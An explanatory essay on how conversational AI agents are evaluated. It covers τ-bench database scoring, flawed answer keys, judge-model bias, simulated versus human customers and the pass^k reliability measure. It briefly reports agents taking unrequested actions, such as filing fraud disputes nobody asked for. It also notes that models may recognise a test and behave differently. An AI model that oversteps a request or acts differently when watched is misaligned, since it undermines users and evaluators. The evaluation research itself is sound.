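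In one airline task, a language model plays a customer called Mia Li. Its instructions are that she wants to change her latest reservation to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. If the airline can't change the booking, she wants the agent to cancel it and book a new one. She should also be concise. The agent doesn't see these instructions, so it has to find out what she wants from her messages.

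The agent has the airline's policy and tools for looking up customers and for booking, changing and cancelling flights. The time is 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024. Under the policy, nobody may modify a basic economy ticket, and nobody may cancel it more than 24 hours after booking.

When Mia asks for the change, the agent looks up her reservation and finds a basic economy ticket booked at 6 p.m. the day before. The agent can't change a basic economy flight, but it can still cancel the booking and make a new one because the booking is only 21 hours old. An agent that sounds courteous could still turn her away by applying only the rule against changes, or change the ticket by overlooking that rule.

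When the conversation ends, a program carries out the correct actions, which the designers wrote down in advance, on a fresh copy of the database. It then compares the result with the database that the agent left behind. In Mia's case, the correct database contains a cancelled reservation and a new one. A wrong date or an extra booking makes the two differ, and the agent fails. Some tasks also require the agent to tell the customer something, such as a total price, and the program searches the agent's messages for that text. Each check gives 0 or 1, and the score is their product:

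score = (database matches) × (required information appears)

The first factor is *state-based scoring*, in which an episode's score depends on the resulting state of the world, not the text. Writing can affect the score only indirectly, for example if a clear question gets a useful answer from the customer.

The method needs tasks with one correct final state, but several restaurants would have been acceptable for Nadia. An evaluator would have to check properties of the booking, such as the number of seats, or give Nadia preferences so exact that only one table would satisfy them.

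### Errors that a matching database can hide

If a customer demands a refund that the policy rules out, the agent should refuse, and the correct final database is identical to the initial one. An agent that explains the rule, one that crashes, and one that promises the refund but never issues it all leave the database unchanged.

*Veritas* (2026) measured how often this matters in τ²-bench, the second version of the test. It took the correct actions for 146 airline and banking tasks, generated other runs from them, including near-misses, and put each run through the official check. It classed 89 of the tasks as "full-power". On weaker tasks, the check caught on average only 53% of the near-misses. On 24 airline tasks, the correct solution changes nothing in the database, so the check couldn't distinguish a correct run from one that did nothing.

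The answer key can also be wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-bench customer who wanted to cancel two reservations and know the total cost of her other upcoming flights. The agent cancelled the right two, added $402 and $306 for the others, and told her the total was $708. The database matched, but the scoring program failed the agent because the expected answer was "1628", which included the flights she had just cancelled.

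This doesn't seem to be a rare mistake. The cleaned version of the airline tasks on Princeton's *Benchmark* page keeps only 26 of the original 50. *SABER* (2025) also used a corrected version of the test, and reports that GPT-5 and Claude 4 scored higher once the flaws were removed. So flaws in the test caused some of the failures on older leaderboards. State-based scoring removes the need to judge each run, but someone still has to decide what the correct result is, and a mistake there affects every model.

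A correct database also doesn't mean the customer had a good experience, and people who rate τ-bench conversations don't always agree with the score.

### What the later versions changed

In the original test, only the agent could act. τ²-bench, released in June 2025, added a telecom setting in which the simulated customer also has 30 tools. The customer may have to change a setting on their phone, and the agent has to talk them through it. The outcome now depends partly on whether the agent explains the steps well enough for the customer to get the phone working, but still not on how elegant the explanation is.

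τ³-bench followed in March 2026. According to Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement, it corrected expected actions and ambiguous wording in the airline, retail and telecom tasks, using outside audits (notably one by Amazon) and suggestions from other developers. It also added voice and banking.

Sierra's *𝜏-voice* page describes the voice version, which reuses 278 existing tasks with the same tools, policies and scoring program. Speech results can therefore be compared directly with text results, which would be difficult if a judge were rating how the conversation sounded. At launch, text models that reason before answering completed about 85% of tasks, and text models without reasoning completed about 54%. Voice agents from three companies completed 31–51% with clean audio, but only 26–38% with accents, background noise and interruptions. Often the agent misheard one letter of a name or email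 address, so it couldn't verify the caller or continue with the task. Victor Barres, one of the benchmark's developers, said that by May 2026 voice agents had closed most of the gap to text models without reasoning. In the launch figures, that is true of the best agent with clean audio, but not of noisy calls.

In the banking setting, the agent has to find the rules in a collection of 698 documents. Tasks average 18.6 relevant documents and 9.5 tool calls, according to Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* page. In one example, a customer disputes a transaction and also wants a higher credit limit. The policies for the two requests interact, so handling the requests in the wrong order leaves the database in the wrong final state.

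At launch the best model, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the banking tasks, and about 40% when it was given the relevant documents, so finding the documents was only part of the difficulty. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4%, but its rate of completing the same task in all four of four runs (pass^4) was 20.6%.

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, publishes more recent scores in its *𝜏²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* and *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark*. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, also publishes them on its *τ²-Bench* page.

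| Setting | Top score | Model | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 99.1% | JT-35B-Flash, level with GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis |
| Airline | 80.0% | GPT-5.1 (20 November 2026) | OpenRouter |
| Banking | 51.3% | Qwen3.8 Max | Artificial Analysis |

The telecom tasks no longer distinguish the best models from one another. The airline figure is a poor guide to what the newest models can do, because OpenRouter runs the test mainly to compare the companies that host each model. The banking tasks are still hard, but Artificial Analysis dropped them from its main index in September 2026, so its list of banking results may not include the latest models.

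### Checklists and partial credit

AutomationBench-AA, which replaced the banking test in the index, has 657 tasks drawn from office work such as finance and customer support. Each task has a checklist of objectives, and the main score is the average share that the model completes. If the model breaks one of a task's safety rules, or guardrails, it gets zero for that task.

GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% this way, but it met every objective in only 41.6% of the tasks. The first figure helps compare models that rarely finish everything, but someone who needs the work done probably cares more about the second. Suppose an evaluator gives Nadia's assistant one point each for booking a table, choosing Saturday, seating nine, avoiding stairs and leaving the cake out of the invitation. The assistant gets two of the five points, or 40%, even though her father can't get to the lunch. If avoiding stairs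 were a guardrail, the score would be zero.

A checklist can accept different outcomes, while comparing the whole database with a single correct version accepts only one. However, the evaluator writing a checklist has to anticipate everything that could go wrong. According to Sierra, many models on the banking tasks do what the customer asked and then add something unrequested, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer asked only for a replacement card. Comparing databases catches the dispute automatically, but a checklist catches it only if the evaluator included a check for it.

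Checking text by program is cruder still. A simple search for the word "cake" would wrongly fail an invitation that promises "no cake and no speeches". Evaluators usually use a judge model for items like this.

### When a judge model decides

*Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) compared a judge with a program that checked the final state, on 99 transcripts from τ²-bench's retail setting. They agreed on 74%. That sounds acceptable until one allows for chance, since two graders who pass most transcripts will often agree without reading them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement:

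κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ was 0.09, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 71% agreement. The judge's disagreements with the program may sometimes have been justified, because its scores could reflect things the database doesn't record, but it clearly wasn't a substitute for the program.

The results depend a lot on what the judge has to decide. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models on 2,620 problems and had one judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, score each conversation separately for dialogue quality and task success. In one problem, the user has heard about a big upcoming game and wants to know the date. The assistant has to find out the sport (basketball), the team (the Los Angeles Lakers) and the month (October), look up the game, and then handle two follow-up requests.

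The judge rated quality on consistency, relevance, efficiency, correctness and adaptability, and the researchers combined these scores into a weighted average. To rate success, the judge looked at each request with the tool results and decided whether the assistant had fully met the user's need. Success is still a judge's opinion, because there is no database to compare and another language model simulated some of the tool results. The judge's success ratings agree fairly well with people's (κ = 0.68), and more closely than its quality scores do (κ = 0.53).

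The two scores ranked the models very differently. GPT-5.4-mini came first on quality, with 0.817 out of 1, but eighth on success, resolving 56.3% of requests. In one conversation, it scored 0.925 on quality and failed every request. GLM-5.2 came seventh on quality and second on success, with 67.9%. Claude Opus 4.8 did well on both, with 0.809 and 69.6%, although it completed all three requests in only 39.8% of conversations.

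The rank correlation between dialogue quality and success was 0.23, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Excluding GPT-5.4-mini raises it to 0.64 for the remaining eight models. These results suggest that a quality rubric can be very misleading about a particular model's success, which nobody would notice without measuring success separately. Nine models are too few to conclude that quality and success are almost unrelated in general.

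Much of GPT-5.4-mini's quality score seems to come from doing little. It made 3.6 tool calls per conversation, the fewest of any model, and the rubric gives higher scores for efficiency, which was the biggest source of differences in the overall quality score. Stopping early is efficient, but 6.9% of the time that GPT-5.4-mini ended a request, it was giving up. Gholami and colleagues never changed the wording while keeping the actions fixed, so this doesn't show that good prose raises scores. It does show that an unhelpful conversation can score highly on a combination of qualities that each sound sensible.

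For each request, the success judge is given only the tool results from that request, so it may mark down an assistant that correctly reuses something it found earlier. That could partly explain why all nine models did worse on both follow-ups than on the first request. Opus 4.8, for example, fell from 74.7% on the first request to 68.6% on the last. But it can't explain GPT-5.4-mini's low success, because that model already had the lowest score, 57.6%, on the first request, when there was nothing earlier to reuse.

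### Good messages in a poor conversation

A judge that reads one message at a time can also miss failures that only show up across a conversation. Song, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with Chinese private messages in *Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue*. Models played friends, relatives or colleagues with a given personality, and each of 16 systems had 100 conversations with the same partner model.

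A program first removed conversations with obvious faults, such as a character admitting to being an AI or repeating a message word for word. A judge model, Qwen3.5-397B, then used a checklist to assess each message on criteria such as natural phrasing, length and fit with the character, with only the previous five turns as context. Finally, the judge read the whole conversation and used a checklist to assess whether the model kept its facts straight, suited the relationship, responded to emotion, took some initiative and helped the conversation develop naturally.

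| System | Average message score (rank) | Whole-conversation score (rank) | Conversations passing every consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, specially trained | 0.983 (joint 1st) | 0.865 (12th) | 49% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, specially trained | 0.983 (joint 1st) | 0.988 (2nd) | 95% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0.961 (8th) | 0.985 (4th) | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.946 (13th) | 0.991 (1st) | 96% |

The small 9-billion-parameter model had the best scores for natural phrasing, concision and rhythm, but it failed at least one consistency check in about half of its conversations, for example by repeating a question or losing track of a fact. GPT-5.5 had the opposite profile. Across all 16 systems, the rank correlation between the writing and consistency scores is about 0.25.

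The ranks exaggerate the differences in message scores, since 15 of the 16 systems scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Whole-conversation scores varied much more, from 0.62 to 0.99. So the problem with message scores was more that they barely distinguished the systems than that they were misleading.

The small model's weakness is not inevitable. The 27-billion-parameter model had the same kind of training and did well on both scores, though it was also allowed to reason before writing. Training may have contributed to the weakness, because the reward in the final stage gave 70% of the weight to single messages and 30% to the whole conversation. During that stage, the small model's message score rose from 0.966 to 0.983, while its whole-conversation score fell slightly, from 0.871 to 0.865. But the share of its conversations that passed every whole-conversation check rose from 32% to 40%, so the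 evidence is mixed.

All these scores come from a single judge, which belongs to the same Qwen family as 12 of the 16 systems. Song and colleagues also trained their own models on the same criteria they used for the test. Their main result, that the trained 27B model outscored GPT-5.5 and Gemini, therefore needs confirmation from human raters. This objection matters less for the contrast between message and conversation scores, because the same judge gave both.

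Combining the message and conversation scores into one number hides the contrast. The overall score weights them equally, and the small model gets 92.4 out of 100, against 96.8 for GPT-5.5. A reader who saw only those figures might well think the small model was slightly worse at both.

### Reducing the influence of style

An assertive tone can make a reply seem more factual. This is a *halo effect*, in which an impression of one quality raises the scores for others. Judge models may show it as well as people, because developers train many of these models on human ratings.

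An evaluator can measure how much style affects a judge by rewriting the assistant's messages in finished transcripts to be longer, more confident or more polished, while keeping every fact and action, and therefore the final database, the same. If the judge passes 50 of 100 original transcripts and 62 of the polished versions, the change in style raised its pass rate by 12 percentage points. It is best to test whole conversations, because a judge's preference for long answers to single questions may not carry over to a twenty-turn transcript.

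*Length control* corrects for one part of the problem with statistics. When a judge compares transcripts A and B, the evaluator fits a model such as

log-odds(judge prefers A) = quality difference + β × (length of A − length of B)

and then works out what the judge would have preferred had the lengths been equal. Suppose the judge prefers A 70% of the time, A is 200 words longer, and β is 0.002 per word. The log-odds of 70% are 0.85, and length accounts for 0.40 of that. The remaining 0.45 corresponds to a preference of 61%.

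In conversations, though, length partly depends on how the conversation went. Nadia's transcript is longer than it needed to be because she had to correct the assistant, and GPT-5.4-mini's were probably short in part because it gave up. Controlling for length would therefore also remove some of the real difference. Controlling for words per reply instead of total length reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

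Another remedy is to have a model rewrite all transcripts in one plain style before the judge reads them. But the rewriter may also change the content. If Nadia asked for nine seats and the assistant booked eight, the rewriter might change the eight to nine and hide the failure. To check for this, evaluators can plant known errors in some transcripts beforehand and count how many survive. Expressions of uncertainty are also part of the content. "I'm not sure this room is step-free" is a useful warning, and deleting every hedge would make a careful assistant look the same as a careless one.

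The most thorough remedy is to hide the prose from the judge. A program or a second model lists what the user asked for and what the assistant did, and the judge sees only that list. For Nadia, the list would show that she needed nine seats without stairs and that the assistant booked eight seats upstairs. The actions should come from the tool records, because the assistant's account of them may be wrong. The judge can't assess the assistant's manner from this list, including whether it was rude or kept asking the same question, so manner needs a separate score.

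Asking a judge to focus on facts helps less. In ToolTurns, the rubric's correctness score alone has a rank correlation of 0.60 with task success, compared with 0.23 for the full rubric. But GPT-5.4-mini still ranks third of nine on correctness, although it resolves fewer requests than all but one of the other models.

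## Simulated users, and what changes when people replace them

The customers in τ-bench are language models too. Mia Li, who wanted to fly to San Francisco on a basic economy ticket, is played by a model working from a short script, and an agent's score depends partly on how the model plays her. The agent's task is easier if she says in her first message that she would accept a cancellation and a new booking than if she waits for the agent to suggest it. A *simulated user* costs little and can repeat a task hundreds of times. But an agent that succeeds with a simulated customer might fail with a real one, so evaluators need to compare results from both.

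### What goes into a simulated user

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the τ-bench script for a retail customer called Yusuf Rossi. He has received a keyboard and a smart thermostat, and wants to exchange the keyboard for one with clicky switches and the thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with a coloured backlight, he would rather exchange only the thermostat. The script also gives his postcode and order number, and describes him as detail-oriented and keen to have everything dealt with in one go.

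The script contains a goal (the exchanges), some private facts (the order number and what he would settle for) and a persona (detail-oriented). The designer also has to decide when the user reveals each fact and when the user ends the conversation. Each choice affects how hard the task is. With a simulated Nadia, the options might look like this:

| Part | Easier for the assistant | Harder for the assistant |
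|---|---|---|
| Goal | Nine step-free seats on Saturday | A lunch her father will enjoy |
| Private facts | Nadia knows the restaurant's name | She remembers only that it was near the station |
| Persona | Answers every question patiently | Replies in two or three words |
| Rule for revealing information | Everything in the first message | Mentions the wheelchair only if the assistant asks about access |
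| Stopping rule | Continues until the booking is right | Leaves as soon as the assistant confirms a booking |

The harder version isn't always more realistic. Someone planning a lunch for a father in a wheelchair would probably mention the wheelchair without being asked about access.

The choices also affect one another. If the goal is vague and the script contains few facts, the simulator has to improvise when the assistant asks about the budget, and an invented answer can lead to a booking that the scoring program counts as wrong. In the sharded experiments, a model gains little by asking a good question because the next piece comes anyway. Good questions matter more when the user answers only what the assistant asks, but an assistant that asks eight questions may lose a user programmed to quit when it runs out of patience. A user who continues until the booking is right gives the assistant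 extra attempts, and each complaint is a hint that something is still wrong.

Measuring the effect of even one of these choices takes many runs. Seshadri and colleagues told simulated customers to use words such as "please" and "sorry" no more than once or twice in a conversation. The agent's success rate on 18 tasks fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, and 11 of the tasks changed difficulty level. But the researchers ran each task only five times, so the agent had just three fewer successes in 90 runs. A task that the agent solves 60% of the time on average will produce exactly three successes in five runs only about 35% of the time, so many tasks would probably have changed level if the researchers had rerun the original prompt.

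An evaluator can read transcripts to check whether a simulator follows its script, as Laban and Hayashi did with 200 of their conversations. But a simulator can follow its script perfectly and still behave unlike a person with the same goal.

### 451 people in the customer's place

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had people play the customers in τ-bench. Roboticists use "Sim2Real gap" for the difference between how a robot performs in simulation and in the physical world. The researchers recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Participants read a customer's script and chatted with the agent, GPT-5.2, which had the test's usual tools and policies. Three people did each of the 165 airline and retail tasks, making 495 conversations. Then 31 language models played the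 same customers with the same agent.

The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with human users. It did better when most of the general-purpose models simulated the user, completing up to 77.8%.

Some possible reasons appear in the transcripts. One customer, Daiki Johnson, wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote "Sure! My name is Daiki Johnson and my ZIP code is 80273" and volunteered that it didn't remember the order number. The simulated customer finished in three turns and the person took eight, though an authentication error caused some of the delay.

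Across all the tasks, 49.0% of GPT-4o's turns contained a polite expression, compared with 15.3% of people's. 1.0% of its turns had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. People were more likely to use accusing language. GPT-4o more often changed course and proposed something else (19.1% of turns, against 8.4% for people).

The figures on changing course are less reliable than the others. A program counted phrases such as "instead" and "on second thought" in every user turn, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake. On a subset of 50 tasks, a different simulator, GPT-5-mini, changed course less often than people did.

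Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated users put agents in an "easy mode", and the success rates support this for most of the models. The researchers didn't vary politeness or message length separately, so the results don't show which difference in behaviour is responsible. People also make some mistakes more often than simulators do, such as misreading the script, and these lower the agent's score.

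The people in the human sample may have been unusually careful. GPT-5 screened the conversations for reasonable effort and faithful role-play, and the researchers kept only those that passed. One researcher checked 51 conversations by hand and judged 40 of them good, but GPT-5 had rejected 6 of those 40. If the screening removed people who were merely terse or impatient, the gap between simulators and ordinary customers could be larger than the study measured.

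### How the User-Sim Index works

To compare the simulators, Zhou and colleagues combined six measurements into a *User-Sim Index* from 0 to 100. Four of them concern behaviour: communication style, how much information the user gives, how the user asks for clarification, and reactions to errors. Each is an average of several counts, such as the share of polite turns. For each count, the researchers calculate a similarity score:

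similarity = 100 × 2 × (smaller value) / (simulator's value + people's value)

For GPT-4o's politeness, this is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. For its short turns, it is about 7.

The fifth measurement is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which compares how often the agent succeeds with the simulator and with people. The researchers sort the tasks into five groups by difficulty, take the absolute difference between the two success rates in each group, and average the differences, weighted by the number of tasks in each group. If the agent does 15 percentage points better with the simulator on half the tasks and equally well on the rest, the error is 0.075. Using groups prevents an overestimate on easy tasks from cancelling out an underestimate on hard ones.

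For the last measurement, the models answer the same survey as the human participants, about the same conversations. The researchers put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1, find the average difference from people's answers, and subtract it from 1. The index is then:

USI = (style + information + clarification + reactions + 100 × (1 − ECE) + 100 × rating agreement) / 6

| User | Style | Information | Clarification | Reactions | Rating agreement (%) | Calibration error | Index |
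|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 0.140 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 0.081 | 60.3 |

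The first row shows how well separate groups of participants matched one another, with an index of 92.7 in the main results and 92.9 in one of the paper's other tables. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator, with 76.0. The largest gap was in communication style, where the best model, Qwen3-235B, reached only 60.8. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while the older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7.

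A simulator with a high index may not predict success well. GPT-5.1 has a much higher index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet but about twice the calibration error. Claude's error is no larger than the error between groups of people, although Claude behaves much less like them. This is possible because ten points of calibration error lower the index by less than two points. An evaluator who wants to predict how often customers will succeed should look at the calibration error first.

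Small differences in rare behaviours, such as accusations, can have a large effect on the behaviour scores. A behaviour that appears in 2% of a simulator's turns and 1% of people's gets a similarity of 67, the same as one that appears in 40% and 20%. The scores also compare averages over all users. A simulator whose customers are all moderately polite could therefore match a population in which some people are very polite and others are rude, even though an agent might treat the very polite people quite differently from the rude ones.

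### When the customer and the score disagree

After each conversation, Zhou and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had completed their task, then compared the answers with the reward, τ-bench's own score. Participants judged 70.6% of the zero-reward episodes successful. They judged 33% of the full-reward episodes unsuccessful or only partly successful, which leaves at most 67% successful, slightly less than for the zero-reward episodes. Their ratings of efficiency, human-likeness and overall performance were also nearly the same in both groups.

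The researchers take this as evidence that the reward misses much of what users value. An agent that satisfied the customer can still fail because of exact matching or a faulty answer key. The reward also counts a correct refusal as a success. One answer participants could give was that the agent had failed because of a policy it had clearly explained, and 81% of the conversations they described this way got full reward. Some of the 33% may be conversations like these, in which the agent did its job but the customer didn't get what they wanted.

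But the participants may have missed serious errors. If the agent tells Yusuf that it has exchanged his thermostat but orders the wrong model, the conversation looks successful. The chat window showed some of the agent's tool calls, but participants didn't know what the database should contain. They also had little reason to check, since no thermostat was going to arrive, whereas a real customer would discover the mistake when he opened the box.

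For the zero-reward episodes, the second explanation seems stronger. Customers care about getting the right product, so if participants had been able to recognise the errors, their judgments should have followed the reward at least partly. Wrong answer keys could weaken the connection, but they would have to be very common to remove it. Hidden errors can't explain why people were unhappy with episodes in which the database was correct, so the first explanation fits those cases better.

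Participants' mistakes may account for more of the disagreement. Someone who misreads the script can ask for the wrong keyboard and be satisfied when the agent orders it, but the conversation still gets a reward of zero. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user for 62.2% of the failures with people, the agent for 24.5%, and both for 11.1%. With simulated users, they blamed the user for 40.0% and the agent for 48.9%. That study used a different agent and only retail tasks, so the percentages may not apply to the larger study. But they suggest that a good part of the agent's lower score with people could come from role-play. Real customers don't have a script to misread, although they also forget things and get confused.

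Simulated users can't replace the survey either. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did, by 55% of the scale, and its overall performance higher by 18%. It judged task success slightly more strictly than people did.

### Participants in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues first tested how much an agent's score depends on which model plays the customer. With GPT-4o as the agent, success on the 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer to 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. Success rates with GPT-4o and Kimi K2 Thinking as the customer were in between. A developer could therefore raise an agent's score by about nine points just by changing the simulated customer. Sonnet 4.5 may have seen the tasks during training, which could explain some of the difference.

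They then asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customers. Eight of the nine groups had about 40 participants and the other had 22, and each person did four tasks. The 18 tasks came from six difficulty levels, three from each, ranging from tasks the agent had never solved in five runs with a simulated customer to tasks it had solved every time. Its average success rate with simulated users was therefore 50% by design.

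The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with participants in the United States. Results with people and with simulated customers differed more on some groups of tasks than this overall rate suggests. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never solved with a simulated customer, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had solved in three of five simulated runs.

The first of these results is partly an effect of how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time will fail all five runs about a third of the time. Some tasks chosen because they scored zero will therefore score higher when rerun, whether a person or a simulator plays the customer. For the same reason, some tasks with five successes out of five will score lower. This can't easily explain the drop from 60% to 39.0% on the middle tasks, but that figure comes from only three tasks.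 The study shows that simulated and human results differ by task, but not precisely how the error depends on difficulty.

The results by dialect were clearer. In the United States, the researchers recruited White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with the first group and 39.4% with the second. The difference was statistically significant after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% versus 33.4%, though the second figure comes from 22 people.

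Because the study recruited only these two groups, it can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between them. But it shows that a single simulated customer can hide a large difference between groups of users. The calibration error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. This gap largely reflects the same difference between the groups, since the researchers compared both with the same simulated results.

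Among participants aged 18 to 34, success rates were 46.2% in India, 43.7% in Nigeria and 43.5% in Kenya, and the differences between countries weren't statistically significant. Giving simulated users a local name and city brought the results closer to those of people in India, made little difference for Nigeria, and made the match worse for Kenya.

Both studies found that simulated customers were too polite. In this one, 39.2% of their turns contained polite expressions, compared with 19.9% of people's. Both also found that agents usually did better with simulated customers than with people, although the reverse was true on the hardest tasks in this one. Zhou and colleagues found simulators too wordy, but here the average simulated turn was about as long as a person's. The two results may be compatible, because an average can hide many very short turns. Both studies asked paid participants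 to play customers in τ-bench, so their agreement counts for less than it would if their setups had differed.

### Attempts at better simulators

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to behave more like a person. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, instructing it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, and show frustration when the agent made mistakes. The share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and frustration became less common. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

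Another approach is to train a model to write the user's side of real conversations with AI assistants, as Naous and colleagues did with *UserLM*. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments for AI agents, assistants do substantially worse with these more realistic simulated users. This would fit the idea that ordinary simulated users are too easy to work with.

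In the τ-bench comparison, however, UserLM-8B had an index of only 62.0. It gave nearly twice as many names, numbers and other identifiers per turn as people did, and sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer service agent. Agents did worse with it than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to UserLM-8B's trouble following a complicated script. An agent's low score with a trained simulator can therefore mean either that the simulated user is realistically difficult or that it is faulty, and someone has to read the transcripts to tell which. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) cites MIMESIS, an October 2026 project that trains simulated users for agents to practise with.

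For many purposes, a simulator mainly needs to rank agents correctly. A comparison is still valid if a polite simulated customer raises every agent's score by ten points, but it may favor the wrong agent if only those that ask few questions gain. Neither τ-bench study can settle whether the ranking holds, because each tested only one agent with people. *SimulatorArena*, by Dou and colleagues, comes closer, using 909 conversations with 18 assistants on mathematics and writing to check whether ratings based on simulated users agree with human ratings. Zhou and colleagues report that simulators with a profile of the user agreed better with people, but they also cite *SimulatorArena* as evidence that adding a profile isn't reliable by itself.

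Despite their results, Zhou and colleagues defend simulation as a fast, repeatable way to compare many models. A single run of their tasks with all 31 simulators takes 5,115 conversations, about ten times as many as their human participants completed. They argue that success with a simulator shows an agent can handle that simulator, and that any claim about real users needs a separate check with people, which can be much smaller than the simulation. This seems right, especially for finding faults during development, since an agent that books the wrong flight for a patient, polite simulated customer has a fault even if real customers behave differently.

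Even with a more realistic user, the model may still recognise a test from other details of the set-up and behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

### Checking a simulator with a small human sample

Suppose a company has used simulated customers to choose between two booking agents and wants to know whether to trust the result. The following procedure is based on Zhou and colleagues' recommendations and the weaknesses of both studies.

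1. Choose about 30 tasks that cover every type of request, including easy and hard ones. Use one set of simulated runs to estimate difficulty and a new set for the comparison with people. Otherwise, tasks that looked very hard or very easy by chance will make the simulator seem less accurate than it is.

2. Recruit people who resemble the eventual users in language, age and experience. Give them the facts as short notes, so that they have to find their own words, and tell them when they may stop. Have three people do each task with each agent, which makes 180 conversations. Keep the tools, policies and scoring the same as in the simulation.

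3. After each conversation, ask whether the task succeeded. Then show the participant the final booking and ask again. If many people change their answer, they couldn't see the agent's errors in the chat. If they still approve of a booking that got no reward, the answer key may be too strict, or the participant may have misread the notes.

4. Read the failures from both the human and the simulated conversations, and record whether the user, the agent or the answer key was at fault. Keep people who were curt or impatient in the sample. Report the results both with and without conversations in which the user departed from the notes.

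5. Compare success rates, behaviour and ratings separately. With 90 conversations per agent and a success rate of about 65%, the margin of error is roughly ten points either way, or somewhat more because several people do the same task. That is enough to notice a gap like the one between 63.6% and 77.8%, but not a gap of five points. For the difference between the two agents, the margin is about 14 points, so a close result needs more people.

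6. If the simulator needs changes, use half of the tasks and participants to improve it and the other half to test it. Repeat the check when the agent, the type of task or the expected users change substantially.

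## Repeating, lengthening and stressing the conversation

A simulated user can repeat a conversation, extend it for as long as the evaluator likes, and argue whenever the script calls for it. Suppose Nadia's assistant books nine step-free seats today. One good transcript can't show whether the assistant would do so again tomorrow, still remember the wheelchair forty messages later, or hold firm if she wrongly insisted that the upstairs room was on the ground floor.

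### Running the same task again

Sierra introduced *pass^k* with τ-bench. It is the chance that all k runs of a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If a task succeeds with probability p on each run, its pass^k is p^k.

The evaluator doesn't know p and has to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. Suppose the agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. Write C(n,k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Of these selections, C(c,k) contain only successes, so the estimate for the task is

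pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k)

With 6 successes in 8 runs, pass^1 is 6/8, or 0.75. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight runs, and 15 of them contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or 0.21.

Raising the success rate to the fourth power is simpler, but it overestimates pass^4 on average. Here it gives 0.75^4, or 0.32. The same bias appears in a task with a 50% chance of success, whose true pass^2 is 0.25. If the task is run twice, the squared success rate will be 1 a quarter of the time, 0.25 half the time and 0 a quarter of the time, which averages 0.375. The counting formula gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.25.

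Programmers more often use *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k)

For the same 6 successes in 8 runs, pass@4 is 1, because any four runs include at least two successes. This score makes sense when a test can pick out a working program from several attempts, but Nadia asks for one booking and needs it to be right.

Two agents with the same average can differ a lot in pass^k:

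| Measure | Every task succeeds 80% of the time | Four tasks in five always succeed, the fifth never does |
|---|---|---|
| pass^1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass^4 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| pass@4 | 0.998 | 0.80 |

The second agent is easier to work with because its owner can find out which tasks it fails and give those to someone else. Real agents seem to fall between the two. If GPT-5.5 had the same 37.4% chance of passing each of τ-bench's banking tasks, its pass^4 would be only 2%. Its actual pass^4 is 20.6%, so the model must be fairly dependable on some tasks and fail most of the time on others.

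### Fifteen models, five runs each

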